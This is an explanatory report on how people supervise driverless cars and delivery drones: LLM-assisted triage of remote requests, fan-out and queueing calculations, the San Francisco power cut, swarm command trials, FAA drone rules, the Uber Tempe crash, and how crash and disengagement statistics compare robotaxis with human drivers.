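FleetAgent keeps the human assistant and tries to reduce their workload. Each car sends a compact list of lane lines, nearby objects and their predicted movements, and its own planned path. A language model explains the scene and rates how urgently the car needs attention, from 0 for a safe and efficient plan to 10 for immediate danger. The assistant can then start with the most urgent car and read a short explanation before looking at the video. Peng and colleagues report a 19.9% lower intervention failure rate than a general-purpose model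 that received the same information as text. The average response took 4.4 seconds, which is acceptable for a stopped car but far too slow for one about to crash.

They trained and tested it on recorded drives, and created many of the bad plans by swapping in a path from a different kind of manoeuvre. Real mistakes may be harder to recognise. The compact message also contains only what the car has detected. If a car recognised the Austin bus but missed its stop arms, the explanation would probably repeat the error. If the system sent the image instead, the second model might find what the first one missed, but two models trained on similar data may fail in the same unusual scenes. Before replacing human assistants with such software, a company should measure whether the car and the software are wrong at the same time more often than the car and a person are.

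## How many cars or drones one person can supervise

Remote staff save a company money only if each of them can look after many vehicles. A taxi firm with one remote assistant per robotaxi would need as many people as if each car had a driver. How many vehicles one person can supervise depends mainly on how often they need help and how long the help takes, but supervision is hardest when many vehicles need help at once.

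### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can supervise at a required level of performance. A simple estimate uses two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can carry on before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for five minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 30 seconds. While that drone flies alone, the person has time to help ten others, so the fan-out is 300 / 30 + 1 = 11.

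But people can't switch between drones instantly. If the person needs another 30 seconds to work out where the next drone is and what it was doing, each interaction takes a minute and the fan-out drops to 300 / 60 + 1 = 6. To get back to 11 without speeding up the switch, engineers would have to double the neglect time to ten minutes. A display that shows at a glance what each drone needs can therefore raise the fan-out as much as halving how often the drones need help.

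The number of cars one person can supervise also depends on how well the cars must perform. A stuck robotaxi that has stopped safely can wait an hour for help if it only has to avoid a crash. If it also must not hold up a bus, it can wait perhaps a minute, so one person can supervise far fewer cars.

### A test with up to 15 drones

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, calculated the fan-out for a building inspection and then tested pilots on either side of it. The pilots wore a headset that showed a miniature 3D city, with simulated drones moving through it. The drones inspected the walls by themselves, but a pilot had to launch them after charging and deal with those that lost their GPS signal. Pilots could also send a drone to a different wall. Early trials gave these times:

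| Task | Time it takes | How often each drone needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Launching after charging | 5 s | Every 526 s |
| Changing the route | 51 s | Every 1,050 s |
| Flying by hand | 38 s | Every 1,050 s |

Overall, each drone needed attention every 263 seconds, for 24.81 seconds on average, so it took up 9.4% of the pilot's time. Dividing 263 by 24.81 gives a fan-out of 10.6, the number of drones that would take up all of the pilot's time. The result doesn't need 1 added because the 263 seconds run from the start of one interaction to the start of the next.

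Six experienced pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each. The researchers paused each flight three times for a freeze-probe test.

| Drones | Score on questions about the drones (out of 1) | Inspection points covered per drone | Workload rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 39.6 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 38.2 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 32.1 | 6.3 |

Pilots lost track of the drones' condition when they supervised somewhere between five and ten, fewer than the calculated limit. This isn't surprising, because ten drones would leave a pilot free only 6% of the time, with almost no slack if two lost their signal together. Each drone inspected nearly as much in a fleet of ten as in a fleet of five, so a company that looked only at output might not notice that ten were harder to supervise until something went wrong.

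Output per drone fell with 15 drones, but this may be partly because the drones had few inspection points left to cover on the wall. Together, they covered about 482 of the 532 points.

With five drones, the pilots rerouted individual drones to finish the job faster, but with 15, most left the drones on autopilot and responded to alarms. One licensed pilot found five comfortable and would fly 15 only in a simulator. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper bound, because real drones have communication delays and mistakes have worse consequences, and they consider five to ten the practical range. That range is rough because it comes from six pilots and seven-minute flights.

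### Sharing a pool of agents

In the fan-out formula, each person has their own set of vehicles. Robotaxi companies instead send each request to whichever agent is free, so the agents work more like a call centre. In February 2026, Waymo reported having about 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. No agent follows 43 cars at once, so this is a staffing ratio and can't be compared directly with a fan-out. Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how many requests the cars send, which Waymo doesn't disclose.

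As an invented example, suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road and all 70 agents are at work. Each car sends one request an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute:

agents busy on average = 3,000 requests × 1 minute / 60 minutes = 50

That leaves 20 agents free on average. If each agent had 43 cars of their own instead, the workload would be the same, but 71% of requests would have to wait, because each agent would be busy 71% of the time. The average wait over all requests would be two and a half minutes. In a shared pool, a request waits only if all 70 agents are busy at once, which happens to about one request in 200.

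These figures come from standard queueing formulas, which assume that requests arrive independently of each other and vary in length. The same formulas show what happens as the cars ask more often:

| Requests per car per hour | Agents busy on average | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Almost none |
| 1.2 | 60 | 1 s |
| 1.3 | 65 | 5 s |
| 1.38 | 69 | 52 s |
| 2 | All 70, with 100 needed | Grows without limit |

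People in the cars would barely notice an increase from 1 request to 1.2. A further 15% increase would raise the wait from one second to almost a minute, so a company that watches only its waiting times would get little warning that its pool was nearly full.

In the last row, 6,000 requests arrive every hour and the agents can answer only 4,200, so in the formula the queue grows for ever. A real queue would level off, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. With these numbers, it would settle at about 830 cars, more than a quarter of the fleet, each waiting about 12 minutes.

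The example probably overstates the normal load. At any time, some cars are charging, being cleaned or parked, and if only 2,000 were on the road, an average of 33 agents would be busy instead of 50. Waymo's cars also resolve most of their requests before anyone replies. But agents take breaks and work in shifts, and demand for taxis has peaks, so agents could be overloaded at busy times even if the daily average looks manageable. We can't tell from the ratio alone whether one agent for every 43 cars is more than enough or too few.

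### The San Francisco power cut

Requests don't always arrive independently. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator for robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) described what happened to its cars.

Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and cross without help, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from an agent that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. The first lights failed at about noon, and this caused no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and the agents took longer to reply. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except in areas still without power.

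Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, which is a stop of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest (at most 63), somebody had to fetch the car. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency workers moved a car.

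Waymo argues that the total overstates its effect on traffic because it includes stops behind other vehicles and at congested merges. This is reasonable, but the filing also leaves out figures that could count against the company. The regulator asked how long the stoppages lasted before anyone took corrective action. Waymo said when it suspended the service but not how long the stops lasted, so a car that blocked a junction for two minutes counts the same as one that blocked it for forty. The filing also omits the number of requests and the number of agents on duty. It is Waymo's own account, written for a regulator that was considering new rules.

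A small part of a fleet can overload a pool in this way. In the earlier example, 50 of the 70 agents were busy on an ordinary day. If 500 cars in one city each sent a confirmation request every five minutes, and each answer took half a minute, another 50 agents would be needed. Cars in other cities would also have to wait, even though the traffic lights there were working.

Waymo chose to detect the problem sooner and reduce the number of requests, rather than hire enough agents for the worst day, most of whom would have nothing to do for the rest of the year. An alert now goes off when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests.

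This should help with the next power cut. It will help less with a flood or an earthquake, which would raise different questions, and it won't help at all if the mobile network fails, because the cars won't be able to send requests.

A more general remedy would be for cars to consider the length of the queue when deciding whether to ask, since a longer wait makes asking less worthwhile. In the earlier example of the bag or the box, the right answer was worth 7 points, so if a long queue raised the penalty for asking from 2 points to more than 7, the car would do better to go around the object without asking. This only works where the car has a safe option that doesn't depend on an answer. At a dark junction full of pedestrians it may not have one, and then it has to wait or find somewhere to park.

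### From piloting to choosing plays

A person can steer only one drone at a time, so to direct dozens, they have to command groups rather than individual drones. The computer scientist Julie Adams, quoted in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, compares this to a quarterback in American football, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

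In the system that Adams's team tested, a play to inspect the outside of a building works roughly like this:

1. The commander points at a building on a 3D map and chooses the play.
2. Software picks nearby drones that have the right cameras.
3. Each drone plans its own route, flies there above the rooftops and descends to look at the walls.
4. If a battery runs low, another drone can take over that drone's part.
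5. The drones fly back to the launch area when they have finished.

The commander can also choose particular drones for a play, but that takes longer.

With plays, the fan-out formula counts groups of drones instead of single drones. If a group of ten drones needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, one person can supervise 11 groups, or 110 drones. This holds only if the software handles the problems of individual drones. If a person still has to rescue individual drones by hand now and then, each rescue takes as long as before, and a large fleet will need many of them.

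### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They based this on a field exercise that the military research agency DARPA ran in November 2021 in a mock town on a US Army base. Small drones and wheeled vehicles had to find and secure targets, represented by printed tags, while other tags stood for enemies that could disable a robot. Two commanders took turns supervising from indoors, out of sight of the robots, using a virtual-reality headset.

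Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software used these to estimate workload. An estimate of 60 or more counted as overload. Only 377 of the 12,181 estimates, about 3%, reached that level, but they were spread over eight of the 12 recorded shifts. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, often in cold or windy weather and with unreliable communications.

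Some periods were more demanding than the average suggests. On 16 November, with official visitors watching, the commander sent out 74 robots in the first 35 minutes. About 16% of the estimates in that period showed overload, compared with under 5% during the rest of the shift. Many robots blocked each other as they left the launch area. The commander would usually have let them sort this out, but stepped in early because the visitors were there to see a swarm in action.

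The longest overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. It came after most of the visitors had gone, when the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active, how many the enemy had disabled and how many needed new batteries. The commander could direct the swarm quickly using plays, but working out its state could still take minutes. In fan-out terms, this is the time needed to regain context, and it can grow with the size of the swarm even when the time needed to give a command doesn't.

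The result may not apply directly to a delivery company. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours every week. One person commanded the swarm, but others watched the robots for safety, changed batteries and walked around with a device that revived disabled drones. The figure of 100 also includes simulated robots. On the visitors' day, the team had 91 real ones, and the commander reached 103 different vehicles only after 30 simulated ones had joined.

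The workload estimates could be too low or too high. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used a fixed average for visual workload, although one commander rated vision as the largest part of the job. The estimates could have missed moments when there was too much to look at. But stress also raises heart rate, so some estimates from the visitors' day were probably too high.

A mission can also succeed if the commander loses track of several robots. A drone that stops responding in a mock town leaves the mission with one fewer drone, but over a real street it could fall on somebody. The trial is good evidence that a trained person can direct a very large group towards a goal, but a delivery company would also have to show that each drone stays safe while nobody is attending to it.

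### When the number of drones changes

Fleet size changes during a mission as drones break down, recharge or join from elsewhere. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested whether the change itself affects the operator. In two online experiments, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and afterwards the viewers reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

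After small increases of two or four drones, people generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when they had seen the larger number twice in a row. After small decreases, they tended to rate it the same or higher. The pattern faded when the number changed by eight or more. Hunt and colleagues think some of the earlier effort lingers after a small decrease, while a large change resets the person's state. They suggest adding drones a few at a time and removing many at once.

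There is a simpler explanation for the ratings after small changes in the number of drones. Someone who has just rated 12 drones as 5 may also rate 10 drones as 5, because the two clips look much the same. Ratings would then lag behind the number of drones even if no effort carried over from the earlier clip. Small changes also made little difference to how often people got the colour right, and the paper reports no tests of statistical significance.

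The effect of large changes on accuracy seems more useful. People made more mistakes when the number of drones jumped by eight or more than when it stayed the same, and fewer after a large drop. A supervisor who suddenly takes over a colleague's drones would face such a jump. But the experiment tested only whether people could spot a missing drone, which software can do for them. It did not include giving commands or solving problems, which Hunt and colleagues expect to take up most of a real operator's time.

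### American rules for drone supervisors

Part 107, the current US rule for small commercial drones, allows a pilot to fly only one drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a separate rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Companies with large or fast drones, or with big fleets, would need a full operating certificate, and for them the rule would replace the traditional pilot with two new roles.

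An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. A flight coordinator would oversee individual flights. Neither would need an FAA pilot's certificate, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, but the company would have to run a training programme. Lower-risk operations, including some package delivery, could use a simpler permit.

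The proposal leaves the number of drones per person fairly open. According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case, so a company would probably have to justify how many drones it assigns to each person.

The White House has been reviewing the final rule since 10 July, according to AVweb. The rule may not differ much from the proposal. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* that the final version would closely follow what was already public.

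The FAA received more than a million comments on the proposal, and pilots' organisations told it the rule would add to the risks for crewed aircraft, according to Flying. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the first-round comments concerned right of way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone in some areas. Crop-spraying pilots fly low enough to meet drones regularly, and the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) warns that many of the provisions "severely endanger" low-flying crewed aircraft. In VAI's *Part 108*, the helicopter industry responds that crewed aircraft should always have priority and that drones must carry technology to detect and avoid them.

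The pilots have a strong case, because it is hard to give way to a small drone you can't see. Their demand for automatic avoidance also fits how drone companies want to work. A coordinator with 20 drones can't watch the sky around each one, so the drones have to avoid other aircraft by themselves, whoever has priority. If a company relied on the coordinator for this, its fan-out would be close to one.

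Coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the drones directly. DLA Piper (2025) reports that numerous drone operators objected to losing manual control. The FleetScape pilots used manual control when a drone lost its GPS signal, flying it to a more open space before turning the autopilot back on.

Manual control is a reasonable backup for a small fleet, but it becomes less useful as the fleet grows. Each time those pilots took over a drone by hand, they spent 38 seconds on it and paid little attention to the others. A coordinator who almost never flies by hand would also be out of practice, which was Bainbridge's objection to leaving people to handle only emergencies. A company with a large fleet could keep a few trained pilots to take over single drones, so that coordinators could go on supervising the rest and wouldn't all need to be pilots.

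### How many drones a delivery company needs per person

Adams told Oregon State University that delivery drones make business sense at scale, but that one person will have to be responsible for very large numbers of them. How large is partly a matter of cost. Suppose a coordinator costs $40 an hour and each drone makes two deliveries an hour:

| Drones per coordinator | Coordinator's cost per delivery | Wait for the last drone if all need help at once |
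|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | None |
| 10 | $2.00 | 4.5 minutes |
| 20 | $1.00 | 9.5 minutes |
| 40 | $0.50 | 19.5 minutes |

The last column assumes that the coordinator spends 30 seconds on each drone, as might happen if a sudden storm hit the whole area. The drones in Adams's trial could typically fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on their batteries, so with 40 drones like those, some would run out of power before the coordinator got to them.

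Going from one drone per coordinator to ten saves $18 per delivery, while going from 20 to 40 saves 50 cents and doubles the longest wait for help. A company gets most of the savings at fairly modest ratios. It could safely go higher if every drone could land or return home on its own, because then nobody would have to reach the last drone in time. The most informative evidence for the FAA in assessing a company's ratio would be a drill in which all of one coordinator's drones need help in the same minute.

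## Testing with people and measuring against people

Before a company lets a car drive with nobody at the wheel, it usually tests the car with a safety driver. This protects the public only if the safety driver is watching. The test results are also hard to interpret, because they depend partly on a person who won't be in the car when it drives on its own.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

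| Time before impact | The system | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Identified an emergency and held off braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 s later |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
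| 0.02 s | Switched off when the driver took the wheel | Began to steer |

Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the record of how the object had moved. It therefore predicted that the woman would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, although she was steadily crossing the road. Its design also didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

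Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried about hard braking for false alarms. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not if it could only reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. If it had braked at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the moment it identified the emergency, it would have hit her at about 17 miles an hour, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

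The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The woman was about 107 metres away when the system first detected her, and nothing blocked the view. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped in under 60 metres.

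The safety driver had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The driver therefore had a lot of practice at monitoring uneventful trips.

### What Uber had removed

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then had the safety driver record events on a simpler tablet and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

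Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, and the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations.

A camera recorded the safety driver, but managers rarely checked the video unless someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

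The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only partly fits this case, because the driver chose to watch a show. But Uber had made her the only protection in an emergency, and it knew that some of its safety drivers weren't watching the road.

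When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Bainbridge's limit for effective monitoring is half an hour, and drivers could still go two hours without a break, so the second person and the camera probably matter more than the break. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and cut its top test speed from 45 miles an hour to 25. Its own software no longer paused before braking, and it kept an object's history when the classification changed. In 2019, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published guidance on choosing, training and overseeing safety drivers.

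### Why counting takeovers misleads

For years, California required companies to report disengagements of their test cars, and people used the numbers to rank the companies. The state defined a disengagement as switching off autonomous mode because the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Critics thought this definition let companies withhold some incidents, according to VentureBeat.

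Suppose two companies test identical software for 10,000 miles on the same streets, and it makes five dangerous mistakes in each fleet. The first company's safety drivers are cautious, so they take over 50 times and catch all five. The second company's drivers take over three times, catching three mistakes and missing two. The second company would rank far better by disengagements, although its testing was more dangerous. A company can also improve its figure by moving its cars to quieter streets.

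California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the last annual summary before the rules changed, covers more than 9 million test miles. It warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out cars operating under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service.

New rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, dropped disengagement reports. In California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that they gave no "meaningful safety insights" and included precautionary and routine takeovers. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) sets out what companies must report instead, along with crashes and miles:

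- takeovers in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably
- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away
- hard braking by test cars on roads with a limit of at least 35 miles an hour, if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second

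These definitions are clearer, but they can still miss important events. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the Tempe crash. If the safety driver had looked up and taken over in time to save the woman, a company might not have classified the takeover as a response to a malfunction. Most of Waymo's stops in the San Francisco power cut probably wouldn't count as immobilisations either, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

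### Replaying a takeover without the person

A better question than how often people took over is what would have happened if they hadn't. Counterfactual simulation tries to answer it:

1. The computer loads the recording of the road and traffic just before the takeover.
2. It removes the person's steering and braking.
3. It lets the driving software continue.
4. It moves the other road users according to a model of how they would behave.
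5. It checks whether anything collides, and how hard.

In 2020, Waymo published results from about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with safety drivers. Its cars had been in 18 real collisions or minor contacts, and simulation predicted they would have been in another 29 if the safety drivers had not taken over. Counting only the real ones would have left out more than 60% of the total.

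The fourth step is the weakest. The simulation predicts too many crashes if the other drivers never react, as in Ren and colleagues' reconstructed scenes, and too few if they all react promptly. A company should therefore simulate each takeover with several kinds of reaction and publish the range of results.

Volvo simulated the Tempe crash assuming perfect sensors and a woman who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. In the 17 variations without a collision, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In reality, she looked towards the car about a second before it hit her. If she had frozen in its path, some of those 17 might have ended in a slower collision.

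Uber ran its own simulation of the crash using software from September 2018, and the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that Uber fixed the faults in this crash, but weak evidence about other crashes, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong.

### Which human should the car beat?

A simulation can also replace the car's driving software with a model of a human driver. Waymo's reference model, NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), is never drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, so it is better than the average driver, and arguably better than any real driver over a whole year.

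Waymo's researchers based the model's response time on surprise, because a fixed figure, such as 1.5 seconds, would be too slow for some situations and too fast for others. A driver expects another road user to act in a certain way, and responds once the evidence has contradicted that expectation strongly enough.

Suppose a driver sees a van waiting at a side road and thinks there is a 5% chance that it will pull out. The van starts to creep forward. Every fifth of a second, the driver sees movement that is three times as likely if the van is pulling out as if it is staying put. The driver's estimate rises to 14%, 32%, 59% and then 81%. If the van lurches out instead, so that the ratio is 20 rather than three, the estimate rises to 51% and then 95%. A driver who responds once the estimate reaches 80% would respond after 0.8 seconds in the first case and 0.4 in the second. These numbers are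 invented, but Waymo's researchers fitted their model to human responses in real crashes and near misses.

In 2022, Waymo tested NIEON on reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In the role of the driver responding to somebody else's mistake, NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the software has changed and the real crash record is much larger. The test also covered only crashes that people had caused, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

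Regulators use a different reference, the "competent and careful" driver described in guidance for UN Regulation 157, the rule for Level 3 cars. When another vehicle cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 to start braking, and then 0.6 to reach full braking of 0.774 g. If the other vehicle is 10 metres a second slower, the driver needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid hitting it. Under the guidance, a crash after a closer cut-in counts as one that a person couldn't have prevented.

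This standard may be too low for a machine. A car that started braking after 0.3 seconds would need only about 12.5 metres to stop, but under the guidance it wouldn't have to avoid a crash that a person could not avoid.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", words close to those British law uses to define careless driving. This standard covers far more than braking, including giving way and choosing a sensible speed, but the Act gives no response times, and somebody still has to turn the standard into tests.

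### How many miles prove anything about deaths

About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. If a driverless fleet had exactly that death rate, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be:

P(no deaths) = exp(−1.2 × n / 100 million)

This falls to 5% when n is about 250 million. A fleet that has driven 250 million miles without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no worse than 1.2. Any deaths raise the distance it needs:

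| Deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so it has passed the first threshold. But its cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. The California State Assembly counts two deaths reported to NHTSA since 2021 across all companies. If we count deaths regardless of fault, as Waymo does in its own comparisons, Waymo hasn't driven far enough to pass this test.

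That doesn't mean its cars are as dangerous as human drivers. The test is hard to pass, because even a fleet with half the human death rate would have at least one death in 250 million miles 78% of the time. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, though crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, while a death in any crash involving a Waymo counts fully against Waymo. The national figure also includes rural roads and motorways, whereas Waymo's taxis have mostly driven on city streets.

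Comparing more common events gives an answer sooner. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for average drivers. If the estimate for average drivers is right, the reduction would be at least 85%, even allowing for chance in so small a number of crashes.

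Small samples can mislead here too. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. A fleet with the human collision rate from the IIHS study described below would average about four over that distance, but would have two or fewer 23% of the time.

### What the crash comparisons found

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's website applies the same methods to the 271.3 million miles and reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The reduction is 96% for crashes between vehicles at junctions and 48% for front-to-rear crashes.

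The main difficulty is making the two sets of crashes comparable. Companies had to report even minor contacts, while people report only about half of all crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, instead read the description of every crash involving a highly automated car from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of the 736 crashes, only 22% met this standard, including 64 that involved a Waymo with nobody driving.

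Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, or 4.1 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. If the researchers had also counted the minor contacts, Waymo's rate would have been roughly seven per million, and it would have looked worse than human drivers.

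In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and people would have had about two crashes over that distance.

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the size of its advantage is less certain than its existence because Waymo and IIHS measure it differently. Their studies count different crashes, and IIHS found a larger reduction for injuries than for crashes overall. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while IIHS used the average for the urban area. That adjustment is reasonable, since busy districts have more crashes, but it can greatly affect the result.

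The average for human drivers includes drunk people and people in old cars. A comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles accounted for old cars by including a benchmark for recent cars with modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those recent cars.

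None of this covers other companies, because they don't publish enough mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* includes all of them by comparing the share of crashes of each type, which requires no mileage but can't show how often cars crash. Suppose human drivers have 40 crashes at junctions and 60 elsewhere, while a driverless fleet has 4 and 30 over the same distance. Crashes away from junctions make up 60% of the human total and 88% of the fleet's, even though the fleet has half as many of them.

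### Why a supervised record doesn't predict a driverless one

The earlier formula for uncaught mistakes at Level 2 needs another term here, because a person who intervenes can also cause a crash:

crash rate together = m × (1 − c) + h

Here m is the rate at which the car would crash without a person's help, c is the share of those crashes that the person prevents, and h is the rate of crashes that the person causes by intervening. Before the Tempe crash, for example, one of Uber's safety drivers swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

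When the person leaves, the rate becomes m, which we can't work out from the supervised record unless we know c. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe on a track and in simulation. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills in the test and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. If safety drivers prevented 99.9% of those crashes and caused none, the supervised cars would crash about as often as ordinary drivers.

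California now requires 50,000 miles with a safety driver before a company can test a light vehicle without one. Without intervention, Autoware would crash about 150 times over that distance, but with such good safety drivers, it would have an 86% chance of finishing without a crash. The state also reviews the company's safety case, its argument and evidence that the car is safe. This review is necessary because 50,000 supervised miles without a crash show very little about how safe the car is without a safety driver.

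Supporters of supervised testing can reply that companies replay every takeover as well as checking the crash record, so they would easily spot a system that needed 150 takeovers. The replays help, but they include only the mistakes that somebody caught or the software flagged. A company should therefore remove safety drivers gradually, starting on slow streets where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone.

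The opposite mistake is to test the machine alone and assume that the person and machine together will do at least as well. Ford could test how BlueCruise follows a lane without learning that its drivers would keep looking at a screen. A track test of a Waymo wouldn't have shown that a remote agent would give the wrong answer about a school bus. Driverless results don't carry over to supervised cars either, because Waymo's record doesn't measure how well an owner watches a Level 2 system, and the Level 2 car may be less capable than a Waymo.

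### Testing the pair

To measure c directly, researchers can plant a fault and see whether the person catches it. The fault must come after a long, uneventful drive, and the person must have their own phone with them and no hint of what is coming. The test needs many people because each person is alert after the first fault and can't be tested again. If 60 people all catch the fault, the true failure rate could still be 5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 people with no failures. In the track study by Victor and colleagues, more than a quarter of the drivers hit the obstacle, so a much smaller test would have been enough to find that problem.

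A company could test its remote assistants by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their ordinary queue, including near the end of a night shift. It could then count wrong answers without putting anyone at risk. Airports already test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures.

A carmaker could study how people behave over months, which planted faults can't show, by releasing a new Level 2 feature to a random half of the owners who want it and comparing crashes per mile between the two halves. The comparison should include miles driven with the feature off, in case owners become worse at driving by hand. The difference in crash rates would reflect the combined effect of complacency, lost skill and any real benefit. Carmakers already send updates over the air in stages, so choosing the first group at random would add little work.

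### What evidence exists for drones

Drones have nothing comparable to Waymo's crash record. American operators must report accidents that cause serious injury or significant damage, but there is no public count of each company's flights or hours, so outsiders can't calculate accident rates. There is also no obvious human baseline, because hardly anyone delivered groceries by hand-flown drone before automated ones arrived.

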